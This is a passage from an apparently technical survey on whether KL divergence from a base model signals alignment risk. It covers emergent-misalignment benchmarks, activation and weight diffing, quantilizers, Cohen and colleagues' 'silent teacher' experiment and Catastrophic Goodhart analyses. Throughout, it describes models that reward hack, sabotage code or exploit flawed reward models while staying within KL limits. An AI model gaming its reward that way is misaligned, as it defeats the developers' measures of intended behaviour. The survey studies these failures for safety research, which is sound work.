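The maximum density ratio ranks the harmful model first, but only if the test includes the right prompt. A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. Harmless differences also make the ratio very large over long replies, because small increases at each token multiply.

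*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends running a fixed batch of neutral text through the base model and the trained model and calculating the forward KL. It also advises comparing training runs at the same step, since a model trained for longer has had more time to drift. Using the same text makes the comparison fair, but neutral text leaves out the situations in which a model is most likely to do harm. Prompts that offer chances to cheat or cause damage would be more informative about alignment risk.

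According to the guide, a higher forward KL isn't better or worse in itself. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a run starting from the base version of OLMo 2 7B in which KL divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs. Lambert describes this pattern as healthy, but adds that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Developers therefore already treat KL divergence as a warning sign, but mainly of failed training.

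For the anchor claim, the ideal measure would be distance from human behaviour. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's language. It treats human language as a fixed but unknown distribution, because nobody can compute it. A base model can be used instead, but it makes prediction errors and is influenced by any machine-written text in its training data.

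### Scoring behaviour

Behavioural tests measure what a model does, so they can show whether a change was for the better. Researchers give the model the same prompts before and after training, and people or another model score the replies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 3,202 test items for emergent misalignment, covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans.

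For each open-ended prompt, the model writes ten replies. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, score each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the behaviour being tested. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for behaviour. Domingues and colleagues calculate the change in each behaviour separately for each judge, then average the two results.

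They also try to separate misalignment from other effects of training. They leave out test items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code is not tested on writing malware. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they train a second model on the same prompts with good replies. These second models show almost no bad behaviour, which suggests that the test prompts themselves do not provoke it.

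A single score can still hide differences between models. Domingues and colleagues found models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but very different mixtures of behaviour. The cut-off for counting a reply as misaligned can also hide changes. If every reply's behaviour score dropped from 90 to 35, the measured rate of misalignment would stay at zero. Domingues and colleagues therefore test other cut-offs to see whether the ranking of models changes.

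The judges are another source of error. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judge models can give the same verdict repeatedly while strongly favouring a reply because of its position in a comparison. Some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the rankings between benchmarks. Scoring replies one at a time avoids position bias, but a judge that works well on one kind of test may still be poor on another.

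Domingues and colleagues measure change from an instruct model. A true base model would be awkward to use here because it often continues a question instead of answering it, and the coherence filter would throw out many of its replies. Researchers could prompt it to act like an assistant, but the result would then depend partly on the prompt.

### Internal representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models with a small KL divergence between their outputs can still have different internal representations, at least for the class of models it studies. This is probably less of a problem for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which start with identical internals, but output distance alone still can't show that nothing inside has changed.

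As a language model processes text, each layer updates a running list of numbers for every token. These numbers are activations. Researchers can run the same text through both models and subtract:

δ = h(trained) − h(base),

where h is the list of activations at a given layer and token. The length of δ shows how far the internal state has moved, and its direction can reveal what the training was about.

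*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the activation difference δ over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, for each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. One model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When the researchers amplified its average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to such traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, so the lack of an obvious trace doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the model only slightly.

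To measure a particular trait, researchers need a direction for it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned reply. It averages the activations over each reply, subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one, and averages the differences across prompts. Scaling the result to length one gives a trait direction v. The change in the trait is v · δ, the projection of the activation difference δ onto v.

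In two dimensions, a model that moved by (3, 4) is a distance of 5 from the base model. If the trait direction is (1, 0), it has moved 3 towards the trait. A model that moved by (0, 5) is also 5 from the base model but has not moved towards the trait. If the direction is right, projection can therefore separate harmless from harmful change, which total distance can't do. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that its direction may also capture differences in content or style. If the misaligned replies were blunter, for example, a model that became blunt could look misaligned.

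A model's position along a direction also depends on the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction associated with a model's usual assistant character, and finds that some natural conversations move the model away from that character. This happens without any change to the model's parameters, so a fair comparison has to use the same conversations for both models. Calculating a trait direction doesn't establish whether it can predict misalignment.

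Model diffing is a broader search for what fine-tuning changed. One tool for it, the crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary of features from the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept and has a separate vector for each model. Adding up the active features' vectors for one model approximately reconstructs that model's activations. If a feature's base-model vector is near zero, the concept appears to be new in the fine-tuned model.

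Such a discovery would be important for the anchor claim because it would suggest that post-training had created something new rather than selected from what the base model already contained. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that many features that appear new are not. The original method penalises long vectors, which can shrink a base-model vector to zero even when the base model uses the concept. The base model may also express the same concept through a combination of other features.

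In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a method that limits the number of active features, without penalising vector length, greatly reduced both problems. It still found features that seemed specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also calls the vector-length test noisy and says that many of the features it flags are shared concepts. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes may be small.

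### Weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up nearly all its parameters. The simplest measure of change is to subtract the old weights from the new, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Dividing by the same quantity for the original weights gives a relative change:

D = ‖θ(trained) − θ(base)‖ / ‖θ(base)‖.

*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) calculates the weights' distance from the base model for each layer, which shows where the weights changed most.

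Weight changes from fine-tuning can be tiny compared with the weights themselves. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of a multilingual decision model, the weights had a norm of 1,427.2, and one round of fine-tuning moved them by 6.34, or 0.4%. Ten fine-tuned versions were between 6.5 and 7.8 apart, at least as far as that round had moved the weights from the original. Models equally far from the original can therefore have moved in quite different directions. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks at direction as well as size, and argues that the main directions of the weight change correspond to behaviours added by fine-tuning.

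Another measure is sparsity, the share of weights that stay the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. The altered weights were spread throughout the network, and the changes to each block of weights spanned nearly every direction available to it.

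Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format with only about two or three significant digits. Near 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.003. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) tracked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that fewer than 1% of its stored weights changed between consecutive updates, but the sparsity was weak in the full-precision copy used for training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that rounding exaggerates the effect, but argues that reinforcement learning itself also tends to make only small changes to some weights.

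Training that changes few of a model's weights can still have obvious effects. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights stayed the same when it was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Yet its written reasoning became hard to read and switched between English and Chinese.

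## What does a limit on KL divergence guarantee?

Developers who want a model to stay close to its reference model usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from its reward. They hope that the reward model makes few serious mistakes on replies the reference model would plausibly write, so a trained model that stays close will have few mistakes to exploit. A limit on KL divergence guarantees very little about rare disasters unless it is tight. It guarantees even less if the reference model only imitates the people we trust.

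### The penalised objective

The penalty predates chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Natasha Jaques and colleagues took a model already trained to predict sequences and trained a new one to earn reward while staying close to it, a method they adapted from control theory. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to human feedback in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They gave a reply y to a prompt x the adjusted reward

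R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own replies, the log-ratio is the reverse KL. They either kept β constant or adjusted it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives this as the typical objective for RLHF. When the reference is a supervised fine-tuned model, the penalty applies to the final model's divergence from that early assistant and does not measure how far the assistant already was from the base model. Some training for reasoning uses no penalty.

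For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π || π₀).

The best possible policy has a simple formula. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. So the optimum is π*, which is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

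In the earlier example, the base model gives two replies 50% each. If one scores a point higher than the other and β is 0.455, the optimum gives them 90% and 10%. Halving β raises the higher-scoring reply to about 99%. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the general rule that the odds between any two outputs shift by a factor of exp(reward gap/β). When the reference model gives two images equal probability, their odds at the optimum depend only on the reward, including any errors in it.

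By the same rule, rare behaviour can become common. Suppose one kind of reply makes up a millionth of the reference model's output. It will make up half of the trained model's output if its reward is 13.8β higher than that of every other reply, since 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards so that those for the reference model's replies had a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, with β at 0.1, the required advantage is 1.4 standard deviations.

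Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward is perfect. Researchers had seen models trained without the penalty become repetitive and less fluent. On this account, the penalty is meant to preserve the range of things a model can write, which isn't the same as keeping it safe.

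Their reading fits the idea that post-training selects a character. If the reference model is a mixture of characters, the optimum multiplies each one's weight by the average of exp(r/β) over that character's replies. If raters enjoy flattery, the flattering character will therefore gain weight, and the formula does not correct for their mistake. Korbak and colleagues separate this kind of failure, where the target is wrong, from the failure of training to reach the target, and a KL penalty could leave a model with either problem.

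### How much more likely can a bad event become?

Now set the reward aside and suppose only that the trained model's KL divergence is below some limit. Pick any bad event, such as a reply that contains sabotaged code. Let p₀ be its probability under the reference model and p its probability under the trained one. Sorting all the replies into two groups, bad and not bad, can only lose information about how the models differ, so the divergence between the two-group versions is no larger than the full one:

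p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ KL(π || π₀).

A model can reach this limit exactly by changing how much probability each group gets while keeping the relative probabilities within each group the same.

If the reference model produces the event one time in a million, solving for the largest p gives:

- 0.1 nats: about 1.2%
- 1 nat: about 9.5%
- 10 nats: about 76%

At 13.8 nats the event can become certain. These are not extravagant budgets. Even Amini and colleagues' small film-review model had moved 6.76 nats.

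Making the event rarer in the reference model does little to lower its worst-case probability, which depends mainly on the logarithm of p₀. If p₀ is one in a billion, the worst-case probability at a limit of 10 nats falls only from 76% to 52%. The same limit guarantees less than a 1% chance of the event only if p₀ is below about one in 10⁴³⁷.

The limit gives an upper bound on how likely the bad event can become, not a forecast. In most training runs, most of the divergence probably comes from changes in tone, format and correctness. But if the reward favors the bad event, training will use the divergence to make that event more likely, and the limit was meant for those cases.

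The guarantee also depends on how the reference model behaves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training on checkable tasks, points out that a KL limit implies a small chance of reward hacking only when the limit is small and the reference model rarely hacks. If the reference model cheats on 5% of coding problems, a model kept close to it will cheat too.

A limit on KL divergence gives good habits even less protection. As the earlier example of admitting mistakes showed, a model can drop a rare habit while diverging from the base model by only about 0.01 nats. This is a concern for anyone hoping that a KL penalty will preserve human norms, since many norms show up only occasionally.

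A limit measured from a recent version of the model, rather than from the base model, is weaker still. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a bell curve that moves the same distance in the same direction at every step. If each step is d nats from the previous one, K steps end up K² × d nats from the start. A hundred steps of 0.01 nats therefore end up 100 nats away, even though the steps sum to only 1 nat. The example isn't meant to model PPO specifically.

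### Capping the ratio instead

There is an older proposal that does much better on rare events. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's design for a "quantilizer". Take a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. Rank the actions by expected utility, keep the top 10% of the distribution, and choose at random from those. Since the quantilizer discards nine tenths of the distribution and scales up the rest, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. In general, if q is the share it keeps, then

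π(y) ≤ π₀(y) / q for every action y.

The expected harm from using a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from acting on the trusted distribution directly, for any measure of harm that is never negative. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a big heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. Picking at random is very likely safe, but picking the apple that scores highest on some flawed test might reliably find the rotten one.

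Similarly, if you draw 16 replies from a model and keep the highest-scoring one, no reply becomes more than 16 times as likely as it would be in a single draw, because the one you keep has to be among the 16.

A quantilizer that keeps the top one in 22,026 actions has a KL divergence of 10 nats from its starting distribution, because exp(10) is about 22,026. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million bad event to at most 2.2%, while the worst policy with the same KL divergence raises it to 76%. This is because the quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by the same factor, whereas the worst policy raises only the probability of the bad event.

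The Rényi family of measures covers the ground between KL divergence and a cap on the ratio. With its parameter α set to 2, the measure is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is a divergence based on squared ratios. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that a χ² penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. For an event with a base rate of one in a million, the worst cases are:

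| Limit | KL divergence (α = 1) | Rényi divergence (α = 2) | Log of maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

A cap on the ratio applies to only one choice, so a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth and makes 20 decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of 20 actions 10²⁰ times as likely. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results.

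The cap also limits unlikely good outputs as much as unlikely bad ones. If a language model writes a correct proof of a hard theorem one time in a billion, a cap of exp(10) lets it succeed at most about 0.002% of the time. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a similar problem with Sudoku. If an AI can solve the puzzle but not in the way a person would, its imitation of a person will rarely reach a solution. A quantilizer built on that imitation will rarely reach one either, unless it keeps only a tiny fraction of top-ranked outputs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation largely for this reason, judging that they would reduce performance too much.

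Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when quantilizers offer the best guarantee. Carey models the designer's true score as the stated reward plus a hidden part the designer forgot to state, and assumes that human demonstrations do reasonably well on the hidden part. If the hidden part can only lower the score, or raise it by a limited amount, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee of any strategy. If it can raise the score without limit but lower it only by a limited amount, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. If it can both raise and lower the score without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

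Carey then tried quantilizers on three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, the stated reward for a simulated hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true score in all three games. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one to satisfy the theorem's conditions. Even in the pinball game, the guarantee didn't strictly apply, because neural networks trained on a few hundred or thousand demonstrations only approximate a true quantilizer.

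### When the base model is only an imitation

So far we have assumed that we trust the reference model. But the anchor claim is about human norms, and a base model is a prediction of human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) ask whether a policy that stays close to this prediction will also stay close to what people would do.

Pretraining makes KL(τ || π₀) small, where τ is the policy of the trusted people and π₀ is the base model that imitates them. The penalty in reinforcement learning keeps KL(π || π₀) small, where π is the trained model. We would like KL(π || τ) to be small as well, but this doesn't follow, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distance does, so two towns that are each within five kilometres of a third are within ten kilometres of each other.

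Suppose the trusted people never sabotage their work, and the base model gives sabotage a probability of one in a million. The base model imitates them very closely, with KL(τ || π₀) at about a millionth of a nat. But by the bound above, one nat of further training could raise the chance of sabotage to 9.5%. The trained model's divergence from the people would then be infinite, because it gives a positive probability to sabotage and they give it zero.

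A good imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability. To study this, Cohen and colleagues use an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that might be generating people's actions and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. As it observes more actions, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

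Their main theorem concerns what happens when something unprecedented occurs. Call the event E. From then on, there is a policy that earns almost the maximum possible reward and has a limited KL divergence from the imitator, totalled over the rest of its life. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe E, the reward function and a target score, plus a constant. It doesn't depend on how the people behaved or how long the policy goes on running. The proof works roughly like this:

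1. Take any program that might explain the actions seen so far. Write a twin that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy that earns near-maximal reward and follows it.
2. The twin needs some number Δ of extra bits, to describe E, the reward and the target. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the twin and the original make the same predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart.
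4. When E does happen, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeker does, and the KL divergence is at most Δ × log 2 nats.

The last step applies the earlier bound to the twin, which is another character in the mixture. Selecting it adds at most log(1/wₖ) to the KL divergence, and this limit stays the same whatever the twin does afterwards.

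How worrying this is depends on Δ. Ten nats is only about 14 bits, which wouldn't describe much of a reward function in any ordinary programming language. A thousand bits is 693 nats, but the limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime, and at 0.01 nats per token an agent would reach that total in about 70,000 tokens. It could also imitate people faithfully at first and use all of its allowed divergence later. The target score makes Δ more uncertain, because the number of bits needed to describe the score also depends on the probability the imitator gave to the entire history so far. Cohen and colleagues say this term is harder to interpret, though they think simple patterns could keep it small.

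More training data barely helps. It will include some simple events that had never happened before, but new ones keep becoming possible, if only because time passes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to the development of self-driving cars, where developers have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions nobody has recorded.

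Total variation distance would make a worse limit than KL divergence. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let the probability of our one-in-a-million event rise to 10%, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL limit at least ensures that anything impossible under the base model stays impossible, but this rules out very little, because a careful imitator gives almost every event a nonzero probability.

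### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines. The teacher was a policy built on top of the same base model and trained with reinforcement learning to make the student sound happy. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1. The transcript ended at 256 tokens.

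They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it stopped constraining the teacher once the teacher found a strategy with enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning anything. So they built the teacher's network with a strict limit on KL divergence of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The teacher learned to send empty lines, because the student tended to reply with an empty line, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth half a point. Short turns also left room for more turns. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher established this pattern early and switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't force the silence every time, but it used nearly all of its budget on the attempt.

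GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better. It chose the base model over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. It chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher 82.3% of the time.

Most of the divergence came at the start. After a few silent exchanges, the base model also assigns high probability to more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total KL budget, the average KL divergence per token halved, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence and not the average per token. A long transcript can have a low average even if the model switched to strange behavior early on.

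They also argue that the teacher's behavior differed more from people's than from the base model's. Ten nats is enough to raise an event's probability from one in 22,026 to certainty, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This is a guess about the training data, which they didn't measure, and the web does contain scripts and worksheets with speakers' names followed by blank lines.

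The experiment supports part of the theory, because reinforcement learning with a modest KL budget moved an imitator into a simple pattern that humans would find odd. In the theorem, though, the pattern is simple because it maximises reward, whereas the pattern in the experiment, silence, is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed that step, and that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. The bad-event bound alone predicts much of what they saw, without any unprecedented event. They did seven training runs and discarded one because the teacher had learned too little. All seven used the same base model and the same very crude reward, so the result is more useful as a demonstration that this can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

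### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator, which averages over the programs it considers plausible, with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible programs and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three programs give a 10%, 2% and 0% chance that a person would delete a file, the pessimistic imitator gives that action a probability of zero. Where the programs disagree, its probabilities add up to less than one, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

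Write ν for the pessimistic imitator. If the true description of the trusted people is somewhere in the set, ν never gives an action more probability than they do. The ratio π/ν is then at least as large as π/τ everywhere, so

KL(π || ν) ≥ KL(π || τ).

Limiting the distance from this imitator therefore also limits the distance from the people, which is the guarantee that was missing. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the people would never do, so a policy with a finite KL divergence from it can't do those things either. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

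The set has to be large enough to contain the truth, but a larger set leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Cohen and colleagues showed earlier that these requests become rare over time, in the sense that the sum of their cubed probabilities is finite. However, nobody knows a practical way to build such an imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could have the same blind spot.

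They also accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit a superhuman system's performance. They aim for decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, and say they have no plan for reaching the best possible performance. A cure for malaria, for example, might require experiments no human would have thought to run. We could recognise and reward that cure, but a system that rules out every step a person might not take could miss it.

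### Rewards with extreme errors

The silent teacher exploited a reward that was capped at one point per reply. Rewards without an upper limit create a different problem, even if the reference model is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the reward model's error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their results depend on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors on the reference model's replies.

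A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, with one in x³ of the reference model's replies having an error above x. A policy could copy the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise choose replies with errors above 1,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that chooses replies with errors above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. By choosing replies with even larger errors even more rarely, a policy can reach any average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

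This isn't possible if the errors are normally distributed. Raising their average by m standard deviations then requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so a gain of ten standard deviations requires at least 50 nats.

If the true value V is light-tailed, meaning that its extremes become rare at least exponentially fast, a policy with almost no KL divergence barely changes average V. The heavy-tailed policy therefore gets an enormous reward but does no more good than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, although in their setting the outcome is no worse than not training at all. The outcome could be worse if harm is itself heavy-tailed, as harm from wars and pandemics may well be. By the same mathematics, a policy could then cause very large expected harm while its KL divergence stays near zero.

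These policies exist, but training won't necessarily produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which might still improve V. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL target. In a simple model, an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks are. To gain reward without increasing KL divergence, it has to make the hacks more extreme and either hack less often or make its ordinary replies worse. Once the reward is already large, making ordinary replies worse yields much more reward than hacking less often.

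The results are more favorable when the errors are light-tailed. If V is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, and the errors are independent of V, then weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward is right on average for every level of V, but has errors only for replies of middling value. Choosing the highest-scoring replies then selects mediocre ones with large errors.

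To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for the highest-scoring inputs they could find. Using the best of these inputs in 1% of replies would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. For these models, at least, the catastrophic case looks unlikely. But light tails don't prevent over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues had already found that true quality fell as models moved away from their starting point. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because errors and true value are not independent.

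A reader of Kwa's forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that developers would notice these enormous rewards in the training logs, since a model has to stumble on them during training to learn from them. Kwa accepted the point and revised his claim that such a policy could be impossible to spot from its actions, saying instead that it could be difficult. He still worried about future training methods in which a model works out the reward and pursues extreme cases it has never tried. Another reader asked what happens if both value and error are heavy-tailed. Kwa answered that anything can happen, because KL divergence barely restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity.

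Limiting the reward solves the problem, and it does more than Kwa and colleagues claim. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the formula for the optimum implies that no reply becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the base model, which is the same kind of cap a quantilizer has. With β at 0.1 the cap is 22,026, and the probability of our one-in-a-million event can't exceed about 2.2%. With β at 0.001 the cap is exp(1,000), which rules out nothing. So a KL penalty can give a strong guarantee, but only with a bounded reward, a fairly large β, and training that reaches the optimum. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the reward can also backfire. For example, a trading system whose profits and losses count only up to a ceiling has no reason to avoid a loss far beyond it.

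Another idea is to penalise changes in the distribution of situations the model reaches instead of changes in its actions. A driver who turns the wheel slightly more often near a cliff has barely changed their actions but may have completely changed the outcome, and this penalty would reflect the changed outcome. Kwa thinks this helps but leaves the heavy-tail problem in place if the penalty is still a KL divergence.

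A limit on KL divergence may also fail to separate good changes from bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in small grid-based games: a safe one, one that hacks the reward, and one trained on the true reward. It scores each policy by the flawed reward minus a penalty for distance from the safe policy, and checks whether any penalty strength would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. When distance was measured by KL divergence, no strength did so in two of the four games, in any of the ten runs or for either type of policy tested, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the hack also suppressed the improvement.

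## Does distance predict reward over-optimisation and forgetting?

KL divergence has predicted reward over-optimisation and catastrophic forgetting fairly well. In reward over-optimisation, a model trains so hard on an imperfect reward that it gets worse at what the reward was meant to measure. In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses old skills while learning new ones. A model can have either problem without becoming less honest, or the reverse, so these results only indirectly support the claim that divergence indicates alignment risk.

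### Too much of a flawed reward

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The language model was a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so they measured distance from that model rather than from a base model.

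They tried two ways of optimising. Best-of-n selection draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Either way, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d for the square root of KL(π || π₀), these curves fitted the change in gold reward:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

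The square root makes sense because shifting a bell curve by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so d is proportional to the size of the shift. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt (about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they checked it on up to 60,000 replies (10 nats).

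Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could move further from the base model before the gold reward fell. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

At equal KL divergence, though, best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached different gold rewards. Best-of-n only chooses among replies the model already writes, so all of its divergence comes from preferring replies with higher proxy scores. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, with each step building on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may come from changes that don't increase the reward, such as learning to greet every user.

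Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it through over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. They concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A KL divergence of 10 nats can therefore be a useful warning for one kind of training run but mean little for another.

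They also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but didn't measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect was much like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Training runs with the same theoretical optimum can also differ in how much they over-optimise the proxy reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a weaker KL penalty with a penalty whose reference model is periodically replaced by the current model. According to the formula for the optimum, k rounds of training with penalty strength β lead to the same policy as one round with strength β/k. In the experiments, the proxy rewards matched, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

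### Later tests of the curves

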